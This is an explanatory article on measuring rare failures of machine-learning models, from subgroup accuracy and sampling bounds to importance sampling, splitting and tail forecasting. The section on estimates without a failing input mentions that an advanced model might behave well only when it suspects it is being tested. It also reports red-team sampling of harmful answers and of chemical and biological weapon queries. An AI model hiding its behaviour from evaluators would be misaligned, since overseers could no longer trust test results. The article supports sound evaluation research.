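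Zhou and colleagues had much less success with rare vulnerability types. They retrained the final part of TreeVul with more weight on rare types, which raised accuracy in the rare part of the test set from 60.6% to 61.2%. Focal loss, which gives more weight to examples on which the model is unsure, lowered it to 59.4%. For another model, CodeT5, retraining raised it from 50.7% to 54.5%, and focal loss raised it to 53.4%. Neither method optimises the worst group directly, so these results don't test group DRO. Still, patches for one rare type may reveal little about another, and extra weight would then help less than it does for birds.

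Improving accuracy on the worst group can also lower average accuracy. In a further experiment, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This gives more weight in training to small groups, where accuracy tends to fall most between training and test. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. In 10,000 pictures with the same mix of groups as the training set, about 117 would show waterbirds on land. The change would correct roughly seven errors on those pictures but add about 290 errors overall, so it is worthwhile only if errors in the small group are far more harmful than the others.

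### Searching for groups nobody labelled

Group DRO can still help when some of the groups are chosen wrongly. In CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they trained with the correct labels and 37.8% when they minimized mean loss. But someone still had to guess roughly which attribute mattered. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), on medical imaging, points out that the records available to developers often lack the information needed to define the relevant groups.

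Some training methods need fewer labels because they give more weight to examples that are hard for the model. But a hard example may have a wrong label, and the extra weight then increases the error's influence. These methods also don't identify which patients or inputs are at risk. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to do that.

In *schema completion*, experts list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. The results are clear and reproducible, but this method can't find a subgroup that nobody thought of. For instance, an expert is unlikely to list arithmetic problems that contain one particular number. In *error auditing*, a person looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist discovered the chest drain problem this way, after noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. An auditor can easily overlook a subgroup with only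 a few cases, even if the model fails on all of them.

The third approach, *algorithmic measurement*, uses a program to search for groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the numbers that the network computes just before its final output and used k-means to sort cases with similar numbers into clusters. They then compared a cluster that had many errors with one that had few. For pneumothorax, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing them would probably notice the difference. The method failed for MURA, where degenerative joint disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other, although the classifier was much worse at detecting that disease.

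*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason such searches can fail. Training tends to make a network ignore differences that don't matter for the label, such as how a scanner produced an image. If those differences still cause errors, the affected images may be scattered across many clusters, because the network's internal representations no longer contain the feature those images share.

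Searches also find groups that look worse only by chance. If a model is 97.4% accurate and equally good on every kind of input, at least one of 1,000 random groups of 100 cases will almost certainly have an accuracy of 92% or less. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues checked for this effect in CIFAR-100 by shuffling the labels for the five kinds within each broad class. Shuffling reduced the variance in accuracy between groups by 66% on average, so most of the original variance reflected real differences, but random grouping alone could produce about a third of it.

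A search for failures favours extreme results, some of which are luck, so a standard safeguard is to search in one set of data and measure the accuracy of the suspicious groups in another. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied this principle to single inputs in world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. The study searched for valid starting conditions and actions that lead to large prediction errors, then retested the same failures with new random seeds. Errors on the selected inputs remained high. Inputs close to the worst ones had an average CVaR (conditional value at risk, a mean over the worst outcomes) of 1.252, compared with at most 0.608 for inputs close to ordinary ones.

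In the largest search, which allowed 64 tests per run, the researchers' method found an error above a set threshold in 54.7% of runs, compared with 40.6% for a standard search method and 10.9% for random testing. Its advantage over random testing is clear, but its advantage over the standard method could be due to chance ($p = 0.061$). The researchers also stress that a valid input need not be common. A search can therefore find a failure without showing how often users will encounter it.

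Because groups overlap, an evaluator who looks at one attribute at a time can also find a real gap but attribute it to the wrong cause. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of breast X-rays, considered race, age, breast density and visible features together. Architectural distortion, in which tissue looks pulled out of shape, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality. Race and breast density were not significantly associated with missed abnormalities, though density did affect false alarms.

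### Larger pretrained models

Many developers now start from a large model trained on vast amounts of data, which might include enough examples of groups that are rare in a smaller dataset. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match pictures with descriptions. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters and received no further training for the tests. Besides ImageNet and CelebA, they used UrbanCars, in which a city or country car appears on a city or country background, beside a city or country object such as a traffic light or a cow. These combinations make eight groups, some with two misleading clues at once.

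The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet, average accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were more accurate on average, but model size barely predicted accuracy on the worst group in UrbanCars. Average accuracy also predicted it poorly. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%.

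Larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways too, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only size varied. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13. This is good evidence that increasing size doesn't reliably improve worst-group accuracy, but only weak evidence that it reduces it.

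The training data seems to matter more. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion examples averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of 2.5 billion. The researchers attribute this gap to filtering alone, but the averages cover models of different designs. Models trained on filtered data also did better in comparisons that held the design constant. Low worst-group accuracy can have more than one cause, since a model that tends to answer "country car" whatever the background will do badly on city cars.

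Larger models that answer questions about pictures have similar weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested such models on questions where a misleading clue points to a wrong answer. Accuracy was between 35 and 67 points lower than on questions without such a clue. Two models, with 11 and 32 billion parameters, tied for the highest score on the misleading questions, 37.9%, which is about 3 points below random guessing. Scores below chance would be expected if the questions had been selected because models fail on them, so these gaps don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Further training on misleading examples improved accuracy on kinds of clue not in the training set but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions.

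Larger language models recall more rare facts, but Badhe and colleagues write that increasing model size and data mainly improves recall of frequent ones. Even if size helps with facts, it may not remove gaps between groups of users. Badhe and colleagues cite the ReDial benchmark, on which language models often failed at reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they reliably solved in standard English.

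## How to estimate the probability of a rare failure

The simplest way to estimate the failure rate $p$ is to draw inputs at random from the reference distribution, run the model on each, and divide the number of failures by the number of tests. Searching for weak groups does not give this rate.

Small differences in accuracy matter when a model answers many queries. A model with 99.9% accuracy fails about 1,000 times in a million queries, while a model with 99.999% accuracy fails about 10 times. An ordinary benchmark can easily miss this difference, because the worse model still has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 random questions.

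### How many tests plain sampling needs

Suppose a model passes all of $n$ independent tests. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the evaluator needs about 470,000 tests to support the same claim.

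Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a self-driving car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles without fault. They put the necessary test driving at 100 million miles or more, and for 95% confidence it is about 300 million. (Their appendix also claims that $2/p$ tests have more than a 50% chance of revealing no failure at all. By the formula above, the chance is about 14%.)

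It takes many more tests to measure a rate than to show that it is low. The standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about $\sqrt{p/n}$ for a rare failure. Setting this equal to the error $\varepsilon$ that the evaluator will accept gives

$$n \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests are needed to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. The answer is $10^{-5}/(10^{-6})^2$, or 10 million tests. These would produce about 100 failures, and that count would typically vary by about 10 between sets of tests, so the estimate would be within 10% of the true rate about two thirds of the time. To be within 10% in 95% of cases, the evaluator would need about 38 million tests.

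Both calculations assume that the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, 300,000 tests with no detected failures only show that the failure rate is below 1 in 50,000.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Plain sampling also works for the output tail, where the input stays the same and the answers vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, such as asking for help with a deceptive email. They took each model's greedy answer to every request, then sampled 10,000 answers per request. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

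| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232. The ranking of the models can also depend on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more requests beyond 1,000 samples.

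The right-hand column counts a request the same way whether 1 or 5,000 of its 10,000 answers were harmful, so it doesn't show how probable a harmful answer is. By the bound above, a request with no harmful answers in the sample could still have a harmful-answer rate of up to 3 in 10,000. The scoring model's mistakes also add up over 10,000 answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that never get a harmful answer would still be counted in this column. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the scoring model's error rate was well below that, at least on Olmo's answers.

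### Importance sampling

Most tests in plain sampling are on inputs that the model handles without difficulty. In *importance sampling*, the evaluator deliberately draws more of the inputs that are likely to cause failures, then gives each of those failures less weight to compensate. If $P$ is the reference distribution, $Q$ is the distribution that the tests come from, and $f(x_i)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

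$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 contains a date in an unusual format, and that a model fails on 1% of these requests and on no others. Its failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. An evaluator who suspects that unusual dates cause failures runs 10,000 tests and takes half of them from requests with such dates. These requests are then 500 times as common as in the reference distribution, so each failure on one counts as 1/500 of a failure. The 5,000 tests with unusual dates should produce about 50 failures, which gives an estimate of (50/500)/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need 5 million tests to reach the same precision.

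The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions for any $Q$ that includes every input on which the model can fail. But an evaluator normally has only one set of results, and a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the model also fails on 1 in 100,000 of the other requests, which doubles its true failure rate to 2 in 100,000. The evaluator's 5,000 tests on other requests have a 95% chance of containing no such failure. The estimate then stays at about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate, and nothing in the results indicates a problem. In the other 5% of cases, one of these failures appears with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 21 in 100,000.

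### The cross-entropy method on school arithmetic

When nobody knows in advance which inputs are risky, the evaluator can learn a good $Q$ from test results. In the *cross-entropy method*, the evaluator draws a batch of inputs from $Q$, moves $Q$ towards those that caused failures, and repeats.

Kim and colleagues applied this method to nine templates based on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Each template is a short story with slots for names and numbers. In one, a juggler has a number of balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. Filling the slots in every possible way produces roughly 100,000 problems per template, and the reference distribution gives them equal probability.

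The three models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each problem several times, and its most common answer counted as its final one. A wrong final answer or a tie was a failure.

Failures were concentrated on a few values. In the juggling template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the second fraction was 2/7, one of 31 possible fractions. In one example, the model correctly calculated that there were 84 golf balls but then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a harvest problem, 81% of Gemini's failures involved a field of 35 units. On a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures involved a ratio with 1 cup of water, where the model often converted cups to teaspoons unnecessarily.

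A value can account for most of a model's failures even if the model rarely fails on problems with that value. With 24 answers per problem, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate on the juggling template was 0.034%. If 82% of those failures involved the fraction 2/7, the model still solved about 99% of the problems with that fraction.

In Kim and colleagues' version of the method, $Q$ has a separate probability for each value in each slot. The probability of value $j$ in slot $i$ changes after each batch according to

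$$Q_{\text{new}}(Z_i=j) = 0.1\cdot\frac{\sum_{\text{failures with } Z_i=j} w}{\sum_{\text{all failures}} w} + 0.9\cdot Q_{\text{old}}(Z_i=j)$$

where $w = P/Q_{\text{old}}$ is the weight of a failure. The fraction 2/7 starts with a probability of 1/31, or 3.2%. If it accounts for 80% of the weighted failures in every batch, its probability rises to 10.9% after one batch and to about 53% after ten. Kim and colleagues stopped after ten batches and then mixed $Q$ with the reference distribution, which made up between 10% and 50% of the mixture. With a share of 10%, no failure can have a weight above 10, so one surprising failure can't distort the estimate too much.

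They measured the saving by how many fewer inferences (runs of the model) the method needed for a confidence interval of the same width. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on the harvest template with 16 answers per problem. The median saving over 17 combinations of model and template was only a factor of 4.6, with the largest number of answers for each model and a 10% share for the reference distribution. The method saved no inferences for Gemini on another template.

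The saving depends heavily on the number of answers per problem in the vote. For Gemini on the harvest template, it was a factor of only 1.06 with 4 answers and 2.75 with 8. Voting removes occasional mistakes, so the remaining failures are mostly on problems that the model usually gets wrong, and these failures are more concentrated and easier to target. But a user who asks once gets a single answer, which can fail much more often than a vote. For Gemini on this template, the failure rate after voting fell from 0.87% with 4 answers to 0.095% with 16.

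All three models had over 99.9% accuracy on a template about fish and the smaller fish attached to them, but Qwen failed about 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. With 16 answers per problem, the failure rate was 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini and 0.0614% for Qwen.

This doesn't establish which model is more reliable in general. On a template about dice, also with 16 answers, Gemini failed on 0.34% of problems, gpt-oss-20b on 2.55% and Qwen on 7.2%. The last two rates contradict Kim and colleagues' statement that all error rates were well below 1%.

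The lowest failure rate the method measured was 0.017%, which is 17 times higher than the 1 in 100,000 that the paper's title suggests. For combinations with no failures in a million samples, Kim and colleagues could give only an upper bound of 5.3 per million. (Their two-sided 99% interval gives $5.3/n$ instead of $3/n$.) The method updates $Q$ only after a batch that contains a failure, and at a rate of 1 in 100,000, a batch of 10,000 problems has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

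Unlike most evaluators, the researchers could run the models on every problem in advance, because each template was small enough to test completely. They stored 16 to 40 answers to each problem and simulated the tests by drawing from those answers, which let them check the estimates against nearly exact failure rates. Requests from real users don't come with a short list of slots, and the method saves little when failures are spread over many kinds of input.

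### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues had addressed the shortage of failures eight years earlier, in simulated robots and cars. In one task, a humanoid had to stay standing from a given starting pose, and a fall counted as a failure. The typical trained agent failed once in 110,000 attempts (episodes). Training had taken fewer than 300,000 episodes, but even a random test of 300,000 would have had a 6.5% chance of finding no failure.

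Agents fail much more often early in training. Uesato and colleagues used records of those failures to train a small neural network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. They assumed that earlier, weaker versions of an agent fail in situations similar to those in which the final agent fails. The network only has to rank the starting conditions correctly, even if it gets the final agent's failure rate wrong.

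To find a failure, researchers drew 10,000 starting poses, let the agent try the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. They used importance sampling to estimate the failure rate. If the same starting condition can lead to different outcomes, the most precise estimate comes from testing equally common conditions in proportion to the square root of their failure probabilities. A pose that always leads to a fall should therefore be tested 10 times as often as an equally common pose that leads to one in 1% of attempts.

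They also tested agents that drove a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall was a failure. The search figures below are medians for five agents. The estimation figures are the number of episodes needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
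| Median saving | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving | 14 times | 34 times |

The savings are smaller for estimation than for search because an estimate has to cover every type of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure of any type. Finding a fall took 77 hours with random tests and 6 minutes with the predictor, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes, which reduced the time saving to a factor of 61.

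The predictor also helped choose an agent. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. In the random tests, 36 of them never failed, so those tests gave no basis for choosing among the 36. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random tests. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so taking the last version would also have been a poor choice.

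If the predictor misses a type of failure, the tests will rarely include it, and the estimate will usually be too low, as in the example with the dates. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this and describe some protections. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, and the humanoid predictor also gave higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data. An evaluator can also run random tests alongside, which at most doubles the number of tests, but these are unlikely to catch a missed failure type that is very rare. The method fails if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of the weaker agents.

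The researchers checked their estimates against the results of 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, and argue that the estimates' accuracy shows good coverage of all the types of failure. But an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate is weak evidence of coverage, because a predictor that missed half of all failures would estimate about half the true rate and still meet this criterion. The predictor's advantage over random testing also held for stricter tolerances.

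### Splitting a rare event into steps

Some failures have degrees. A reply can be slightly too long or run on for 20,000 tokens, for example, and an evaluator can use the milder cases to reach the severe ones. Every reply of at least 20,000 tokens is also a reply of at least 1,000 tokens, so

$$P(L \ge 20{,}000) = P(L \ge 1{,}000)\cdot P(L \ge 20{,}000 \mid L \ge 1{,}000)$$

where $L$ is the length of the reply. With more steps, a very small probability becomes a product of several larger ones, each of which needs only a moderate number of tests. Four steps with a probability of one in ten each make a probability of 1 in 10,000.

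Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this technique in RareTrap, a method described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. RareTrap needs only a model's replies, so it also works on commercial models. Very long and very repetitive replies waste computing time and money. The researchers tested ten open models for both kinds, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for very long replies only.

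For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimate took four steps:

1. The researchers sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 878 tokens.
2. Starting from the 100 prompts behind those replies, they generated 900 more whose replies also reached 878 tokens. The longest tenth of this set reached 1,719 tokens.
3. They repeated the procedure from the new top tenth, and the threshold rose to 8,118.
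4. In the final set, about a third of the replies reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. This estimate required 3,700 replies. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one reply of that length.

To generate more prompts, RareTrap makes small random changes to the numbers behind an existing prompt and keeps the new prompt if the model's reply to it still passes the threshold. Another rule for accepting changes keeps the prompts in the right proportions. New prompts resemble the old ones, so 900 of them provide less information than 900 independent ones. The method also needs a graded measure of severity, because intermediate thresholds can't be set if a test only records whether the model failed.

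In each of four comparisons with plain sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval of the plain estimate. Eshra and colleagues do not claim to have confirmed the accuracy of estimates of much smaller probabilities, which plain sampling couldn't check with a reasonable amount of computation. They also warn that ties, where several prompts produce replies of exactly the same length, can bias the result.

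Even an accurate RareTrap estimate doesn't show how often users would see the failure, because the prompts come from an artificial distribution. The program draws 200 random numbers, converts them into 40 points among the token embeddings of a separate surrogate language model, and takes the nearest token to each point. The resulting tokens need not form a sentence or a sensible request. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts with its safety filter.

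The results also depend on which surrogate supplies the embeddings. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 had a 54.5% probability of an overlong reply when it served as its own surrogate, but only 0.93% when the small model Qwen3-0.6B was the surrogate. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for all ten open models, the probability ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The 100% clearly describes how Phi-4-reasoning responds to strange prompts, because a model that wrote 20,000 tokens in reply to every ordinary request would be useless.

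Eshra and colleagues therefore present the probabilities as controlled measurements for comparing models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often the models fail in actual use. A developer could apply the same procedure to a more realistic distribution of prompts, but would need a way to change those prompts slightly while keeping them within that distribution.

### Estimates without a failing input

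Every method so far depends on finding at least some failures. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the risk even when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure, partly because an advanced model might deliberately behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Testers might never see such a model fail, even if it had a small chance of mistaking a test for real use.

The center gives a simplified example of how such an estimate could work. Suppose a detector classifies an action as catastrophic only if 20 separate features of the model are active at the same time, and each is active for 1 input in 100. An evaluator can measure those frequencies on ordinary inputs without ever seeing all 20 features together. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

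$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}$$

This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the 20 features are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be 1 in 100. To be useful, the method would have to detect such dependencies from the structure of the network.

The center's more general proposal treats the model and the detector as one large network and describes the probable values at each layer:

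1. Start with a distribution over inputs, such as a multivariate normal distribution, which has a mean for each value and a covariance for each pair of values.
2. Calculate the mean and covariance of the values after the first layer.
3. Replace the true distribution of those values, which is usually no longer normal, with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance.
4. Repeat this for every layer, and read off the probability that the final output is "catastrophic".

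The calculation never runs the model on a particular input, so it can in principle detect an event too rare to appear in any sample. But each replacement introduces an error, and the approximation fits typical inputs best. The center points out that a feature for lethality might be very useful for estimating the risk of catastrophe but almost useless for describing ordinary behaviour. A procedure that selects the best overall description could therefore leave it out. The center also does not yet know how to build a reliable detector for catastrophes.

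Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested related ideas on small transformers. Their "failure" was a harmless event in which the model's top choice for the next token was a particular token. The probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, and each method could run the model 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually find no cases.

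One method estimates the probability of a target token by recombining parts of the model's activations (its internal values). It records the activations for $n$ inputs and splits each set into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which gives $n^2$ artificial combinations. With 1,000 inputs, that makes a million combinations, some of which may lead to the target token even if none of the real inputs did. Importance sampling, which searched for real inputs that produced the token, gave better estimates than this kind of extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling.

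*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies weaknesses in both methods. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Recombination treats the two parts as independent, which they often aren't, and tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

Which method is better also depends on how much each type of error costs. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss:

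$$\ell = \frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. This asymmetry makes sense if overlooking a danger is worse than a false alarm. But the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using some of the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a similar loss that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates.

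They also developed a method that applies the splitting technique to a model's activations instead of its inputs. At each step, it keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token and generates similar ones. It draws these from a distribution fitted to the model's real activations. If the fit is imperfect, the estimate is biased, and more samples don't remove the bias. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method was more accurate than recombination for the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

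Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have since turned to simpler networks. According to the center's *Competing with sampling*, in 2025 they adopted the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. They conjecture, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*, that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a calculation based on the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

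Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that an improved version of the layer-by-layer calculation clearly outperformed random sampling on wide networks and could also estimate low probabilities. However, those networks had random parameters, so they had not learned any task at which they could fail, and the method had not yet been extended to trained networks.

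## From test results to failure rates in use

A developer who has measured a failure rate before release usually wants to predict how many failures users will encounter afterwards. That number depends on what users ask and how often they ask it, and a test set can differ from real use in both.

### A different mix of requests

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in actual use an *operational profile*. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models and point out that the same software can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. Like mean accuracy, the overall failure rate is an average over request types, weighted by how common each is. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 1,000 questions about drug doses and on 1 in 100,000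 other requests. If 1% of the test requests are about doses, the measured failure rate is about 2 in 100,000. In a hospital where half the requests are about doses, the same model fails about 50 times in 100,000.

An evaluator who knows the failure rate for each type of request can recalculate the overall rate for any mix of types. This doesn't work if the requests within a type also change, as when charCNN had learned to translate keyboard typos but still mistranslated human misspellings, or if the test left out a type, because its failure rate wasn't measured.

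### The effect of volume

If $n$ independent queries each fail with probability $p$, the expected number of failures is $np$, while the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

For a failure rate of one in a million, the two quantities are as follows.

| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
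| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

If one failure is expected in a million queries, there is a 37% chance of no failure, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. People sometimes mistakenly take the expected number to mean that a failure is certain. The expected number is useful when the costs of failures add up, as with refunds, but the chance of at least one failure matters more when a single failure would be intolerable.

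Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks, $n$, without a failure. If the failure rate $p$ is known, reliability is $(1-p)^n$, but in practice $p$ is uncertain, which changes the reliability. Suppose an evaluator thinks the rate is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The expected number of failures in a million queries is one, the same as for a known rate of one in a million, but the chance of at least one failure is only 43%, because there is a 50% chance that the model never fails.

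The formula also assumes that queries fail independently. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore limit their method to tasks that each start in a new chat without memory of earlier ones. In a long session with software tools, one mistake can cause several more. Repeated requests also break the assumption. Suppose a million queries consist of 1,000 different requests, each sent 1,000 times to a model that always answers identical requests the same way. At a failure rate of one in a million, the expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of any failure is only 0.1%, and a request that fails once fails all 1,000 times.

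### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

A model that passes 1,000 tests could still fail up to 3,000 times in a million queries, by the bound for plain sampling. Jones and colleagues get more information from a test of that size by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both produced harmless answers may have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion. The highest probabilities in a small test can help forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

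Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that a share $1/n$ of all queries reach or exceed. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest value is a rough estimate of $Q(1{,}000)$ and the tenth highest is a rough estimate of $Q(100)$. The test contains no direct estimate of $Q(100{,}000)$, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They first convert each probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

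Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow the Gumbel form. The logarithm of the share of queries with a score above $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$, then falls along a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

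They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for $\psi$. When the result is converted back to a probability, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-4}$, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least $10^{-3}$. Making the group ten times smaller multiplies the size of the exponent by 0.75, from 4 to 3. If this pattern continues, the next two tenfold reductions bring it to 2.25 and then 1.69. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 180 answers, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 49.

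The same line can also forecast how many queries will exceed a chosen elicitation probability, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when a model answers every query once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p(x_i))$$

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is very risky. With 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, it is 63%.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, intended to obtain instructions for making it. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, because sampling thousands of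 answers per query would have taken a lot of compute.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 250. If the 72% and the 1.7 refer to the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

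The forecast was too low in 34% of cases with the line and 72% with the simpler method. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so it accounts for a larger number of queries but not for a different mix. The experiment also didn't include attackers who adapt after failed attempts.

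### Failure types missing from the test

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses this method's errors mathematically and finds that its forecasts are usually too high, even if the tail follows a perfectly straight line. When the later set is 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast is high enough to be about right for a set 4.6 times larger than the later set. This fits the finding that only about a third of the original forecasts were too low.

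Even a perfect estimate of $Q(n)$ is not an upper limit. Each of the $n$ queries has a $1/n$ chance of reaching it, so at least one will do so 63% of the time.

Forecasts can run low when a rare type of query is far riskier than the rest. If this type makes up a share $\epsilon$ of all queries, the probability that it is absent from a test of $m$ queries but present among $n$ later ones is

$$(1-\epsilon)^m\,[1-(1-\epsilon)^n]$$

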